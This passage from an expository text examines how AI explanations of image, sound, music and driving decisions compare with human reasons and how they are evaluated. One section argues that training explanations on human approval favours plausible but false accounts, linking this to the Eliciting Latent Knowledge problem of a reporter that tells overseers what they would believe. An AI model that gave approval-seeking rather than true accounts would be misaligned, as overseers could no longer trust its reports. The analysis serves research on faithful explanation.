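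Neither study used pictures, and the favourable result is harder to extend to them. A patient's record already lists every fact in words, so an explanation can repeat the one that mattered. A photograph has no such list, and the feature that mattered may have no name or be too faint to see. An observer might therefore gain less from an explanation of an image label, though neither study measured this. The unfavourable result is safer to extend, because the tests that removed objects from pictures found the same kind of omission.

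### Compared with a person's own reasons

Shoppers who overlooked the effect of position, and people who defended a face they had not chosen, also gave fluent reasons that misdescribed their choices. This does not show that multimodal models explain themselves about as well as people do. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly, using outline drawings of objects, such as an apple, with a set share of the area coloured and the rest white. People and models stated how much of an object must be red before they would call it red, and also named the colours of many such drawings.

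The 173 participants in Nemitz and colleagues' study followed their own rules only loosely, although the researchers conclude that people follow their rules and models don't. Participants who stated a rule at the start said on average that 60% of an object must be coloured, but they switched from "white" at about 33%. For drawings that were half coloured, their answers matched their stated rules only about 30% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of an area is coloured. The overestimate is usually 10 to 20%, so it probably explains only part of the gap. When the researchers instead inferred the rules from people's answers, the two matched more than 80% of the time, which shows that people were consistent but doesn't show that they could state what they did.

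The more telling difference is that people used much the same standard for apples, blue strawberries and plain pentagons, while the models followed their rules less often for objects with a familiar colour than for plain shapes. The gap was 5 to 32 percentage points after allowing for the amount of ink in the drawings. GPT-5-mini estimated the coloured area accurately but broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases with familiar-colour objects. Four of the five models sometimes named the usual colour of an object that was entirely white, which no person did. A listener can correct for a person's slightly wrong rule because the error is similar from one object to the next, whereas a model's rule may hold for pentagons and fail for apples.

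A person's reason can also change what she does later, even if it was false when she gave it, as with the people who later chose the face they had wrongly defended. A multimodal model's reason can affect later answers in the same conversation because it remains part of the input. But giving a reason doesn't change the model's weights, so when a doctor uploads a scan in a new conversation, the model labels it as if it had never given the reason.

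## Learning what people accept as an explanation

Engineers who cannot state what makes a good explanation of a perceptual judgement can try to learn it from people's reactions. They show people several explanations, record which ones work, and have a program produce more like them. The result depends on how they judge whether an explanation works. A person may rate it highly, prefer it to another, or change her mind about a picture after seeing the explanation. These are all forms of acceptance, and none shows whether the explanation is true of the classifier.

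### Ratings and choices

Ratings are the easiest reactions to collect. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) reports that in 2018 Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar had users score how much they trusted different kinds of explanation. Their program mostly repeated the best-scoring kind but kept trying others it had little data on.

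One person's 6 may be another's 8, so researchers often ask people to choose between two explanations instead. A program can turn many such choices into a score s for each explanation by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If people prefer A in 73% of comparisons, for example, A's score is 1 point higher than B's.

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) compares concept bottleneck models by having people choose between their explanations. People saw a photograph, its true class, and the label each of two models gave it, along with up to five of the concepts that contributed most to that label. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 pairs.

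If both kinds of tie count as the same answer, all three people agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs. Two of the three agreed on another 56.4%, and all three answered differently on the remaining 12.1%. Three people picking among the three answers at random would all agree about 11% of the time, so people do share a loose standard.

Karadag and colleagues then tested whether AI judges could predict these choices. Five small multimodal models each scored every explanation from 1 to 9, and a program converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1:

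q = (total of the five scores − 5) / 40

For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33, which gives 0.70. When most people preferred one explanation, the five judges together preferred the same one 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 83.3% when people were unanimous. The best single judge reached 63.3%. The researchers chose this scoring rule from several because it best matched these same choices, so 70.7% is probably a little optimistic.

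The judges did worse when they saw both explanations together and had to choose. Swapping the order of the explanations changed their choice in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

CBX-Bench now ranks concept bottleneck models by their scores from the five judges. On 200 bird species, CaBM came first with a score of 0.71 and was 76.9% accurate. V2C-CBM came last with 0.31, although it was more accurate, at 83.0%. CaBM computes its labels from written captions, which may make its explanations easier to read. It was not one of the three models that people had compared, so its rank depends only on the AI judges. Three of the five people who wrote CBX-Bench also worked on CaBM.

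The judges' instructions include "concept faithfulness" as a criterion, but define it as whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Neither the human nor the AI judges could detect leakage. Karadag and colleagues caution that a high rank does not prove an explanation is fully faithful. This limit matters more once developers start building models to score well, and CBX-Bench invites them to submit new models.

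### Showing explanations until someone is persuaded

Chan and colleagues wanted to learn from what people do instead of what they say they like. Their system, Ardent, leaves the final decision to the user:

1. The user looks at a picture and chooses a label.
2. Ardent shows her the classifier's label.
3. If she is not convinced, Ardent shows an explanation, and she can keep asking for another.
4. She keeps her label or changes it.
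5. Ardent uses her final choice to update its estimate of which explanations persuade her.

In one example, a participant thought a blurry picture showed a ginger cat, but the classifier labeled it "frog". Ardent showed the most similar training picture, which was of a frog, and the participant came to think the classifier might be right.

Ardent assumes that an explanation changes the user's belief in each label a as follows:

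new belief in a ∝ old belief in a × q(e, x, a)

Here q measures how strongly the user thinks explanation e of picture x supports label a. Suppose she gives "cat" a 70% chance and "frog" 30%, and the similar picture has a q of 4 for "frog" and 1 for "cat". Multiplying each chance by its q gives 1.2 for "frog" and 0.7 for "cat", so her belief in "frog" rises to 1.2 / 1.9, or 63%. A heatmap with a q of 1.5 for "frog" and 1 for "cat" would raise it to only 39%, so Ardent should show the similar picture first.

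Ardent cannot observe q directly, so it keeps many guesses of q and gives more weight to those that fit the user's past decisions. For each new picture, it draws one guess at random, according to the weights, and ranks the explanations by that guess. This method, called Thompson sampling, mostly repeats what has worked but still tries explanations whose effect is uncertain.

Thirty-two volunteers tested Ardent on 70 tiny photographs, which Chan and colleagues had chosen to include many that people and classifiers get wrong. The study used five kinds of explanation: two heatmap methods, two that show training pictures, and one that finds the smallest patch that changes the label when covered. One group saw the explanations in Ardent's order, another saw them in random order, and the third saw only the kind each person had named as their favourite at the start.

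| Who labelled the pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 50.0% |
| People alone | 72.5% |
| People with their favourite explanation | 75.7% |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with Ardent | 83.4% |

Chan and colleagues report that Ardent's advantage was statistically significant. Its users also looked at 31.4% fewer explanations. They cannot simply have accepted every label the classifier gave, because they would then have scored 50%.

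The study leaves some doubt about where the gain came from. Each group had only about 11 people, and the figure for people alone combines the first answers of all three groups, so Ardent's users may have been better at the task from the start. No group saw the classifier's label without an explanation, and the label alone may help. Someone puzzled by a blurry picture may see the frog once she reads the word "frog". The favourite-explanation group is also a weak test of whether people know what helps them, because its members got one explanation while the others could ask for more.

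Chan and colleagues hoped that explanations would also reveal the classifier's mistakes. But Ardent is designed to maximise how often the user ends up with the classifier's label, so an explanation that shows her a mistake counts as a failure. People probably became more accurate anyway because they could compare each suggested label with the picture.

To limit manipulation, Ardent can choose only among existing explanation methods, so it cannot fabricate an explanation. It could still learn to choose a misleading method. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, outlines the animal in a photograph almost regardless of what the network has learned, and a user might well find the outline convincing.

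### The case that this rewards persuasion

The main objection to learning from acceptance runs as follows:

1. Training on acceptance rewards any explanation that people accept, whether or not it is true of the classifier.
2. People usually cannot check a claim about what a classifier responded to.
3. They therefore judge the claim mainly by how plausible it seems.
4. Some false explanations seem more plausible than the true ones.
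5. In those cases, training will favour the false explanation.

The first premise just describes the training. The second is true of most users, because people who supply ratings can rarely alter a picture and rerun the classifier. If they have no other information, the third premise follows.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the classifier. Training on acceptance will do little harm if the classifier relies on the same features as people do, because the true explanation will also be the plausible one. But if it relies on image backgrounds, people will often think the true explanation is a mistake.

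Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "bee". The bee determined the label in 70 of them, and a flower did in the other 30. One program explains each label by giving the true reason, while another always cites the bee's wings and hairy body. People approve 90% of the explanations that cite the bee and 30% of those that cite the flower.

| What determined the label | Photographs | Approvals for the true explanations | Approvals for the wings-and-body explanations |
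|---|---|---|---|
| The bee | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| The flower | 30 | 9 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 90 |

Training would favour the program that always cites the bee. Its entire lead of 18 approvals comes from the 30 photographs it explains wrongly, which are the ones an engineer most needs to know about. Hiring more raters would not help, because they would tend to make the same mistake. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as long as training tries enough explanations and keeps the ones people like.

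*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to win trust in wrong answers. More than 200 people took part, and they reported nearly as much trust in these explanations as in ordinary ones. This supports the premise that people have trouble telling the two apart. But the experiment did not involve image classifiers, and the explanations were deliberately misleading, so it does not show how often training on what people accept would produce misleading explanations.

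### Reporting what a model knows, or what people would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The system may have information that the diamond is gone, so its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions using the system's internal state. They train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

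Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training. One reports the information the system holds about the scene, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers match when people are right and differ when the footage misleads them. The developers cannot fix this by adding misleading footage to the training data, because they would label it wrongly.

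The diamond example concerns a fact about the world, but the same distinction applies to explanations of a classifier's labels. A program can report what raised the bee score, or what people would expect to have raised it. In the invented example, the wings-and-body program reports what people would expect. Training on approval favours this program because raters reward it for the 30 false explanations.

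Image classifiers have one advantage over the vault, which is that an engineer can test an explanation by altering the picture, without relying on anyone's opinion. Developers can use the same kind of test in training.

### Rewarding correct predictions

Developers can keep learning from people but reward an explanation only when it helps someone predict the classifier's output, a property called simulatability. Chan and colleagues credit Yeung and others with using this reward in 2020.

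In the bee example, people could read an explanation and predict whether the label will change when someone paints out any flowers. Suppose the label changes whenever the flower had determined it, and never otherwise. If people follow the explanation 90% of the time, those who read the true explanations will be right for 90 of the 100 photographs. Those who read the wings-and-body explanations will be right for 63 of the 70 bee photographs but only 3 of the 30 flower photographs, a total of 66, so the true explanations now score higher.

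#### Teaching a modelled learner

Asking real people to make predictions is slow. In Bayesian teaching, a program picks examples by their effect on a simulated learner. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used it to help people predict which of two labels a classifier would give. The program picks two training pictures from each category, and the probability that it picks a particular set E is

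P(E | x, y) = L(y | x, E) / Σ L(y | x, E′)

Here x is the new picture and y is the classifier's label for it, whether right or wrong. L is the probability that the learner, after seeing the examples, would also label the picture y. The sum covers all the candidate sets E′, so a set that is twice as likely as another to lead the learner to y is also twice as likely to be selected.

In the study, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole". Suppose the learner uses only one activation, which is high for tall, thin shapes and is 3 for this photograph. The learner gives each category a score of exp(−(3 − m)²/3), where m is the average activation of that category's two examples. L is the flagpole score divided by the sum of both scores.

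| Set of examples | Flagpole average | Barn average | L for "flagpole" | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 35% |
| C | 7 | 2 | 0.01 | Under 1% |

Set A might contain short flagpoles that look rather like the weathervane, and barns with nothing thin on the roof. A person who sees these images can understand how a classifier might answer "flagpole", while Set C would lead her to expect "barn".

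In the experiment, 631 people each looked at 150 pictures and guessed which of two labels a "robot" (the classifier) had given each one. The classifier had labeled 50 of the pictures correctly. For the other 100, the choice was between the true label and the classifier's wrong one, so someone who knew every true label and assumed the classifier was always right would score 33%. Some groups saw examples, some saw heatmaps, and some saw both. The table compares 76 people who saw neither with 66 who saw heatmaps and helpful examples (sets with L above 0.8).

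| Pictures | Correct predictions without explanations | With examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly expected the classifier to agree with them, especially about familiar things. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection, and explanations reduced it. But much of the change looks like general suspicion of the classifier. People's d′, which measures how well they distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes regardless of which judgement they favour, rose only from about 0.60 to 0.65 when calculated from the group averages. If people behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 80% of the time, explanations would lower the accuracy of their judgements from about 75% to 72%.

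People seem to have caught errors mostly because of the heatmaps. Across all the groups, showing examples made no reliable difference. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not clearly better when it was wrong. Similarly, L predicted people's performance only when the classifier was right.

A likely reason is that the simulated learner was not much like a person. It used the same network as the classifier, a ResNet-50 with a modified last layer, so it judged similarity from the same activations. Mac Aodha and colleagues had a similar problem when they taught people Chinese characters, and got better results after they based their measure of similarity on people's judgements.

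The method also targets only the classifier's label, not the reason for it. Someone shown pictures of thin flagpoles might correctly predict "flagpole" even if the classifier had responded to the sky.

Yang and colleagues also asked 74 other people which of two pairs of examples had influenced the classifier more. They picked the helpful pair over a random pair 53.1% of the time, and over a deliberately unhelpful pair 64.1% of the time. Learning from such choices would be slow, since people barely distinguished helpful examples from random ones.

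#### Rewarding correct answers about the classifier

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained the system in *CX-ToM* on real people's answers. Its explanations, called fault-lines, give the smallest set of concepts that would have to change for the classifier to choose another label. For example, changing a particular picture's label from "goat" to "sheep" would require adding wool and removing the beard and horns. The system tests these changes on the classifier's activations, so it does not have to generate an altered picture.

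A classifier with many classes allows many such comparisons, and CX-ToM learns which one to show. If the classifier labels a picture "woman", a user who already trusts it to recognise people will learn more from a comparison with "man" than from one with "deer". After showing a fault-line, CX-ToM asks the user about the features that matter to the classifier. It gets a positive reward if the user answers correctly and a negative reward if not, and the reward is higher for shorter conversations. Akula and colleagues trained this part of the system with 15 people.

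In the main test, groups of 12 people with no background in computer vision studied 25 pictures with the classifier's labels, then tried to predict its labels for eight new pictures shown without explanations. They also rated the explanations from 0 to 9 on several qualities, including usefulness.

| Explanation during study | Prediction score | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | – |
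| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 3.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 37.6% | 2.2 |
| LIME | 46.1% | 4.2 |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 3.2 |
| Fault-lines without the learned choice | 69.1% | 6.6 |
| CX-ToM | 72.1% | 6.5 |

People rated Grad-CAM as more useful than SmoothGrad, but they were better at predicting what the classifier would do after seeing SmoothGrad. The same happened with LIME and TCAV. A program trained on these ratings would therefore have made different choices from one trained on their predictions. With 12 people in each group, chance could explain either reversal.

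Most of CX-ToM's advantage came from the fault-lines, since learning which comparison to show added only three points. Akula and colleagues also removed unclear concepts and fault-lines by hand, so the result does not show how well an automatic version would do.

To set the training reward, CX-ToM presumably marks answers about important features against its own analysis of the classifier, so a user who repeats a wrong fault-line will still earn the reward. The final test avoids this problem by comparing people's predictions with the classifier's actual labels, so a wrong fault-line is more likely to lower their scores.

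### Testing where truth and approval differ

Rewarding predictions works only if the test includes cases where the true explanation and the plausible one lead to different predictions. If people in the bee example had predicted the labels of the original photographs, both explanations would have led them to expect "bee", and neither program would have had an advantage. Yang and colleagues addressed this by including two wrong labels for every correct one. When the labels are correct but the reasons are in doubt, developers need altered pictures, such as a flower without its bee or a bee on plain paper.

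People also need explanations they can follow, so developers could still reward approval but subtract points when a spot check shows that an explanation is false. The wings-and-body program led by 18 approvals and was wrong about 30 photographs. If the developers check one photograph in ten, they will catch about three of those errors, so a penalty of more than six approvals for each would cancel the program's lead. A program can run these checks without raters, using the removal tests described earlier.

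Knowing what to check is harder, because people are unlikely to test for a faint pattern from one hospital's scanner unless they already suspect it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several changes to training and, for each, described a case in which the reporter could still learn to say what people would believe. Likewise, a program penalized for false claims about flowers may learn to report flowers truthfully but still give doctors plausible but false explanations of the scans.

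## Explaining decisions about sound and movement

A mechanic can hear that an engine is about to fail, and a golfer can sink a two-metre putt, but neither can fully explain how. Neural networks now do similar tasks, such as labelling sounds, steering cars and controlling robots. Engineers have tried to explain these networks with the methods they developed for pictures, but there is much less evidence for sound and movement. For example, fewer than 1% of the papers in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues dealt with audio.

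### Explanations that people can hear

Sound classifiers usually work on a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. An engineer can draw a heatmap over it, as over a photograph, but most people cannot tell whether a marked patch shows a smoke alarm or a whistling kettle. Overlapping sounds also add together, whereas objects in a photograph hide one another, so a single patch may contain both the alarm and a barking dog.

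*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that plays back the part of a recording that influenced a network's decision. If a network in a house reports an alarm while a dog barks and a baby cries, the user should hear the alarm by itself. An older method, SLIME, divides the recording into stretches of time or bands of frequency and tests how the output changes when it switches them off. Its explanations are slices of the recording, and each slice may contain several sounds at once.

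Listen to Interpret uses non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique that CRAFT applies to a network's activations, but applies it to the sound:

X ≈ WH

Here X is the spectrogram. Each column of W is a pattern of frequencies that tend to occur together, and each row of H gives one pattern's strength at every moment. The system works as follows:

1. A program learns a fixed list of 80 or 100 patterns from training recordings.
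2. A second network, the interpreter, reads activations from three late layers of the classifier and computes H from them. Its training makes this total small: (mismatch with the classifier's answer) + α‖X − WH‖² + β × (sum of the strengths in H). The interpreter therefore has to rebuild the sound and also reproduce the classifier's answer, using few patterns.
3. For the label the classifier gave, a program multiplies each pattern's overall strength by its weight for that label, then divides by the largest result. It keeps the patterns that score above a threshold.
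4. It separates those patterns from the recording and turns them back into sound.

Suppose the alarm pattern has a strength of 3 and a weight of 2, a fridge's hum has 4 and 0.3, and the dog has 1 and −1. The products are 6, 1.2 and −1, and dividing each by the largest gives scores of 1, 0.2 and about −0.17. With a threshold of 0.5 the user hears only the alarm, and with 0.1 she also hears the fridge. Where the two overlap, the program divides the sound in proportion. If the alarm accounts for 2 units at some frequency and the hum for 4, the program assigns the alarm a third of the recorded sound at that frequency.

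Parekh and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 five-second clips of 50 kinds of sound. The classifier was 82.5% accurate, slightly better than people, who average 81.3%. In the main version of the interpreter, the weighted sum behind each explanation gave the same top label as the classifier for only 65.7% of the clips. A variant matched the classifier for 73.3%.

Parekh and colleagues also removed the selected patterns and ran the classifier again. The median fall in the label's probability was 0.113 with a threshold of 0.1, and 0.012 with a threshold of 0.5. Removing as many random patterns as the 0.1 threshold selects made almost no difference, so the selected patterns mattered more than others. But after a fall of 0.113, a classifier that had been 90% sure of an alarm would still be 79% sure, even though the patterns selected to explain the alarm had been removed. They add that removing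 patterns can leave traces in the sound that affect the classifier unpredictably.

In a listening test, fifteen people each heard ten recordings from noise sensors in New York, with explanations from SLIME and Listen to Interpret. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the label. They preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alert signals, though the evidence for alert signals was weak. They preferred SLIME for machinery impacts and had no clear preference for the other classes. Engines, power saws and machinery sound much like the background noise, so the system had trouble separating them.

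The researchers chose only recordings in which the label was right and people could hear the sound it named. A program that isolated barking without access to the classifier would therefore have scored well too. Parekh and colleagues also point out that a classifier may respond to only part of a sound, such as the sharp start of a bark. A faithful explanation would then sound worse than a complete bark. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023) extends the approach to classifiers with built-in explanations and adds a third collection of recordings.

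### Concepts in piano music

A musicologist who wants to know why a network attributes a piece to Mozart would rather hear about the piece's style than see a list of influential notes. *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues, 2022) used TCAV to test musical concepts. The classifier, a ResNet-50, was 93% accurate at identifying which of 13 composers had written a 20-second excerpt. Its input was a piano roll, a grid that records which keys sound at each moment.

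They collected 30 excerpts for each concept. One concept was the Alberti bass, in which the left hand plays the notes of a chord one after another instead of together. Another was contrapuntal texture, in which several independent melodies sound at once.

| Concept | Source of the examples | Raised the score for | Lowered the score for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberti bass | A pianist wrote them for the study | Bach, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven, Brahms | Chopin, Liszt, Debussy, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff |
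| Difficult to play | Pieces that a music publisher ranks as hard | Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Bach, Haydn, Mozart |
| Contrapuntal texture | Fugues by Bach | Bach, Mozart | Schubert, Chopin, Liszt, Debussy |

Much of this is what a musician would expect, but Bach's positive result for the Alberti bass is odd, because composers first used the pattern in the classical period, after his time. Foscarin and colleagues suggest that the concept vector captured something else, since all the Alberti bass examples also had simple harmony. The result for contrapuntal texture has a similar weakness. All the examples came from Bach, so the vector may partly represent his style in general, which would help explain why it raised the score for Bach.

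Such mixtures are hard to avoid in music because the same notes may belong to the accompaniment, the harmony and the rhythm, so changing one of these changes the others. A photographer, by contrast, can put a striped cloth on a table without changing the table.

Foscarin and colleagues also used a program to find concepts by factorising the classifier's activations. The program presented each concept using the five excerpts where it was strongest and five where it was weakest, both as sound and as a piano roll with a heatmap. One concept that separated Chopin from Bach consisted of fast runs up or down the upper part of the keyboard in thirds, sixths or octaves. There is no single word for this pattern, but a musician can hear it at once. Three to five such concepts were enough to reproduce the classifier's choices between two composers.

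Other concepts were hard to name or seemed to combine two ideas. Foscarin and colleagues had not yet tested whether musicologists would agree on the names, so "musicologist-friendly" describes their aim. Their excerpts were also too short to show a piece's overall structure, such as a theme that returns after five minutes.

### What golfers can say about a stroke

In 2001, the psychologists Beilock and Carr asked golfers to describe their last putt in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. According to Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, novices listed about two more steps involving mechanics, such as the position of the hands, than experts did. Psychologists call this expertise-induced amnesia. *The Influence of Sport Expertise on Response and Cognitive Inhibition* presents it as a way for experts to avoid focusing too closely on well-rehearsed actions.

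Expert golfers seem to need little attention for the putting stroke itself. In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, experienced golfers putted just as accurately while doing a listening task, and later recognised more of the words they had heard than novices did.

Attending to a movement can even make it worse. Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) had right-footed football players dribble a ball through a slalom course. Experienced players did better with their right foot when another task distracted them than when they attended to their movements. The reverse was true for their left foot, and for novices with either foot. But attention does not always harm an expert's performance. In Toner and Moran's *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, expert golfers who deliberately adjusted their technique holed as many putts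 as before, although the timing of their strokes changed.

#### Describing one stroke before making the next

The University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* reports an experiment suggesting that asking golfers to explain a stroke, even afterwards, can harm their later putting. Participants practised until they had holed three putts in a row, then spent five minutes either describing what they had done or doing an unrelated verbal task. Then they tried to hole three in a row again. Among the better golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many attempts as those who had not. Describing it made no significant difference to the weaker golfers.

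This resembles the effect of describing a robber's face before trying to identify him. Professor Anderson, one of the researchers, thinks novices may not be affected because they have too little skill to forget. He is less sure about top professionals, since people with long practice in putting their perceptions into words seem to be protected.

Describing their movements may also hinder some novices. Psychologists later taught 80 people who had never played golf to putt. Half started close to the hole and rarely missed. The rest started far away and missed about half their putts, which tends to make learners form and test rules about their movements. Half of each group then wrote about their putting for three minutes, and everyone took 40 putts from a new distance. Among those who had made many mistakes, people who wrote nothing improved from about 25 successful putts to 30.5, while people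 who wrote about putting improved only from 26.3 to 28.8. Writing had no detectable effect on those who had rarely missed. The evidence is borderline, because another analysis of the same scores found no significant effect in either group.

#### A plan, or a list of movements?

Arsal and colleagues doubt that experts have as little to report as Beilock and Carr's results suggest. Golfers who describe a putt for a friend have to explain it, and may fill gaps in their memory with things a coach once told them. Arsal and colleagues cite a review that found that explaining changes how people perform a task, whereas just saying their thoughts aloud does not significantly affect their accuracy. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* raises the concern that even thinking aloud could disrupt skilled golfers by drawing their attention to the separate steps of a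 stroke.

Arsal and colleagues had 52 golfers think aloud while putting from about one and two metres. The more skilled golfers expressed more thoughts than the less skilled ones, and both groups expressed more on harder putts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of their thoughts concerned mechanics. The researchers conclude that golfers' planning and analysis become more refined with skill and remain under conscious control. An expert may therefore be able to describe in detail what she is trying to do with the ball but have little to add about how her wrists move.

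Stating a rule also helps less reliably here than it did in chick sexing. *Motor learning in golf*, a review, describes one experiment in which novices who learned putting through explicit attention to its parts got worse, while those who learned without such attention improved. In another experiment, both kinds of learner improved equally. People given the chick-sexing sheet learned what to look for, and they could already see whether a bead was round. But a novice golfer who is told how to move her wrists may not yet be able to make that movement.

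### Reasons for a driving manoeuvre

Engineers can add a separate program that explains a car's movements without affecting them. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) does this with two networks. The first, the controller, uses camera images and readings of the car's own motion to compute how much to accelerate and turn. After training the controller, the researchers froze its weights and trained the second network to write sentences such as "the car slows down because it is approaching a red light".

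To collect examples of reasons, Kim and colleagues showed people 6,984 videos of human drivers, each about 40 seconds long, and asked them to imagine that they were driving instructors. The viewers wrote down what the driver did and why, for more than 26,000 actions. None of them had been in the car, so if a driver slowed down because she heard a siren, they might have written that she slowed down for a junction. Kim and colleagues accept that the reasons are an observer's rationalisations, and that nobody can supply true examples of the controller's own reasons.

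They therefore tried to tie the sentences to the controller through its attention. The controller divides each picture into regions and gives each a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each region's activations by that region's weight and adds the results, so a region with a weight of zero cannot influence the output by this route. The researchers compared three designs for the text generator. In one, it received the regions as the controller had weighted them. In another, it computed weights of its own, but its training penalised differences from the controller's:

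penalty = λ Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the controller's weight for region i, and bᵢ is the generator's. If the controller gives 0.8 to the car in front and 0.2 to a road sign, while the generator gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the sum is about 0.53. It would be zero if the weights matched. The last design had no penalty, so its sentences could depend on quite different parts of the picture from those the controller used.

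Three judges rated the sentences for 250 stretches of video. The table shows how often at least two of them called a sentence correct.

| Regions used by the text generator | Descriptions of the action | Reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's | 90.8% | 62.4% |
| Its own, with a penalty for differing | 93.5% | 66.0% |
| Its own, with no penalty | 92.8% | 64.0% |

The generator was much better at describing what the car did than at giving acceptable reasons. Tying it to the controller made little difference to the reasons. The penalty's two-point advantage comes from five stretches of video and could easily be chance. Using the controller's own weights gave the worst score.

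The judges rated only plausibility. Like a marked patch of a heatmap, a region doesn't show what the controller responded to there. A red light and the brake lights of the car in front may fall within the same region. Kim and colleagues note that some highly weighted regions may not affect the controller, and they leave testing this to future work.

The researchers could make the attention easier to read by forcing the controller to concentrate on fewer regions. This improved the sentences on most automatic measures, but it raised the controller's average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared at the setting they used in the human test, and to 5.02 at the strictest setting.

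Later researchers have labelled more of these driving scenes. One collection, BDD-OIA, consists of complicated scenes and explains each decision in terms of the objects that influenced it. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes work that measured how well people accepted explanations. People found explanations that marked whole objects more persuasive than those that marked pixels, and explanations in sentences increased their trust.

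### Dividing an action into concepts

It is less clear when a car starts "slowing down" than whether a bird has a beak. Kim and colleagues' controller gives about ten commands a second, or 400 in a 40-second video, while people typically described three or four actions in a video of that length. When two people divided the same video into actions, their segments overlapped by an average of 0.63 (the time they shared divided by the total time they covered). For example, if one person says the car slowed from second 10 to second 18 and another says from 12 to 20, the score is 6/10 = 0.6. Anyone collecting examples of "slowing down" for a concept vector has to settle such disagreements first.

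*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) sets three conditions for a concept that explains an action. The concept must be part of how people think about the task, so "capturing a queen" is a concept in chess but "a higher value in the program's estimate" is not. It must relate to the goal, which rules out "knight on A4" but allows "king safety". And it must apply to many situations. Some concepts, such as bending an arm, describe a series of actions rather than any single one.

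Das and colleagues' definition leaves out actions that matter only because of a later one, such as a pawn move that allows the capture of a rook two moves later. They acknowledge this. The gap is serious because people often want an explanation most when a move has no obvious immediate purpose.

Their system turns each move and each possible explanation into a list of numbers. Training brings the two lists close together when the explanation fits the move and keeps them apart when it doesn't. After a new move, the system shows the explanation whose list is nearest to the move's list. In Connect 4, where players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row, the explanation might be that a disc in column 4 gives control of the centre and makes three in a row.

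Seventy-five people played three scored games of Connect 4, watched a well-trained program play, and then played three more. Those who saw concept explanations improved more than those who saw no explanation, those who saw only the program's move, and those who saw the program's numerical estimates for each move. The system picked a wrong explanation about 14% of the time, but people did about as well with its explanations as with ones taken directly from the experts' rules.

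The other game was Lunar Lander, in which a player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. Almost every action reduces the craft's speed, so the same explanations appeared many times a second. Das and colleagues tried two remedies. One kept only the concepts that mattered immediately, based on limits they set by hand, such as a certain distance from the centre. The other combined repeated actions into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for four steps to reduce tilt. Among 105 people, those who saw explanations with both remedies improved more than those who saw no explanations and those who saw the unedited concepts. Das and colleagues conclude that both remedies are needed when actions come this fast.

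These experiments show that the explanations teach people to play better, but they don't show why the program made its moves. The explanation system uses the positions before and after a move, not the playing program's activations, so it would have given the same reason if somebody had dropped a disc into column 4 at random. Das and colleagues also used the concepts to reward programs during training, so those programs may have learned to pursue them. But nobody had to predict the program's next move, so the experiments did not measure simulatability.

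TCAV and sparse autoencoders could help here because they need only activations, which are lists of numbers. An engineer could therefore apply them to a network that recognises speech or moves a robot's arm. Naming the results would be harder than it is for pictures. She can study a patch of a photograph for as long as she likes, but a speech feature might respond to a fragment of sound too short to recognise alone, and a robot's feature might correspond to a change of grip that has no name.

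### When an action changes what comes next

Two of the methods that work for pictures work less well for a car, because the car's movements change what its camera sees, whereas a classifier's label does not change the picture.

Heatmaps miss causes that are not in the current picture. In one of the networks that Kim and colleagues compared, adding earlier frames and readings of the car's motion cut the average error in the predicted change of course from 12.1 to 6.7 degrees. Much of what determines the steering is therefore missing from a single frame. No region of the picture represents the car's speed, so if the car brakes partly because it is travelling fast, a heatmap will attribute the braking entirely to whatever is in front of it.

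Removal tests have a different problem. An engineer can erase a traffic light from one frame of a recorded video and see whether the controller's next command changes. But if the car would now brake less, it should be a little further down the road in the next frame, and the recording still shows the road from where the human driver was. After a few seconds, the engineer can learn little from the test about what the car would have done.

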